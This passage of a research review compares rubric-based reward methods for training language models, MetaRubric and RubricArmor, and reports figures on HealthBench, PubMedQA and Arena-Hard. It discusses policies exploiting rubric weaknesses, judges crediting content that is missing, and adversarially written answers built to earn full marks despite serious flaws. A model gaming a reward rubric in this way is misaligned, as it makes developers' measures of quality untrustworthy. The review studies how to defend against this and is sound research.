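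A changing rubric makes progress harder to measure, because a rising reward may mean better answers or easier criteria. It can also change which qualities can make up for weaknesses in others. In the same three runs, the average number of correctness criteria fell from about 6 early in training to about 4 at the end, and safety criteria fell from 4 to about 2. The number of criteria for optional extras, such as illustrative examples, rose from about 1 to between 6 and 7. Unless the weights on the criteria compensated for these changes in number, extras could offset more errors late in training than at the beginning. A developer using such a system would also need to grade some answers against a fixed rubric.

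### Keeping the original meaning

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, limit how far the rubric can change. They start from the problem of a judge giving credit for content the answer does not contain. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion, deleted everything that met it, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers again. The judges still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases, respectively. When Fan and Yoon instead deleted only generic statements that did not help to meet the criterion, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases.

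MetaRubric has the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the answer fulfils it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, so an answer cannot make up for missing content with a confident tone. The scores for the different criteria are still added together.

The rubric changes at the end of each training stage. Groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight, within narrow limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model also proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". New wording takes effect only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a panel's on separate answers and a reviewer confirms that the original requirement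 is unchanged. This check reduces the risk that the rubric drifts towards whatever the policy already does. On HealthBench, training still changed the wording or classification of 45% of the criteria.

The accuracy scores for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 10.56 |
| Dr. GRPO with a fixed rubric | 13.28 |
| GRPO with MetaRubric's final rubric, fixed | 9.04 |
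| MetaRubric | 13.02 |

Unlike with AMARIS, the final rubric alone recovered almost none of the gain. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of changes matters, because weights that suit the policy's errors late in training may be wrong early on. That is plausible, but each result comes from one run. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, did slightly better than MetaRubric without changing the rubric.

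MetaRubric did lead on PubMedQA, which is graded against an answer key, with 78.4% against 76.6% for Dr. GRPO and 72.4% for GRPO. The changing rubric is not the only difference between the methods, because MetaRubric also adds altered versions of each prompt and, for most tasks, rewards answers from which a small model can recover key facts.

### Attacking the rubric before training

If most of the benefit comes from better criteria, as the AMARIS results suggest, a developer could repair the rubric before training and then leave it fixed. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this, RubricArmor, which tests the rubric with deliberate attacks. A language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric.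 The method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. For the lighthouse story, an attacker might write a keeper who makes all the required decisions but has no apparent reason for any of them.

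Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, covering areas such as knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best other method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. On one group of tests, the repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, raising the average number of criteria from 4.36 to 4.66. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing out the flawed answers.

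They then used rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts to train three policies and measured each policy in five ways. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. On Arena-Hard, adjusted for style, Qwen3-4B scored 75.6% with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the best other rubric method, and 72.0% before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, a competing method won slightly more often on two unadjusted measures, but RubricArmor led after adjustment for length or style. Its advantage therefore does not seem to come from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

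Repairing the rubric before training keeps the reward comparable throughout training, and the developer has to make the repairs only once. But the policy can still find a weakness that the attacker missed, and if the judge that confirms flaws makes a mistake, a bad criterion can end up in the rubric. The final scores do not show whether quality peaked and then declined during training, as it did in the Rubric Dropout experiments.

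RubricArmor also keeps the ordinary sum with equal weights. A repair only has to make the flawed answer fail one criterion, so with five criteria that answer can still score 0.8. It would then tie with an answer that avoids the serious flaw but misses a minor requirement.
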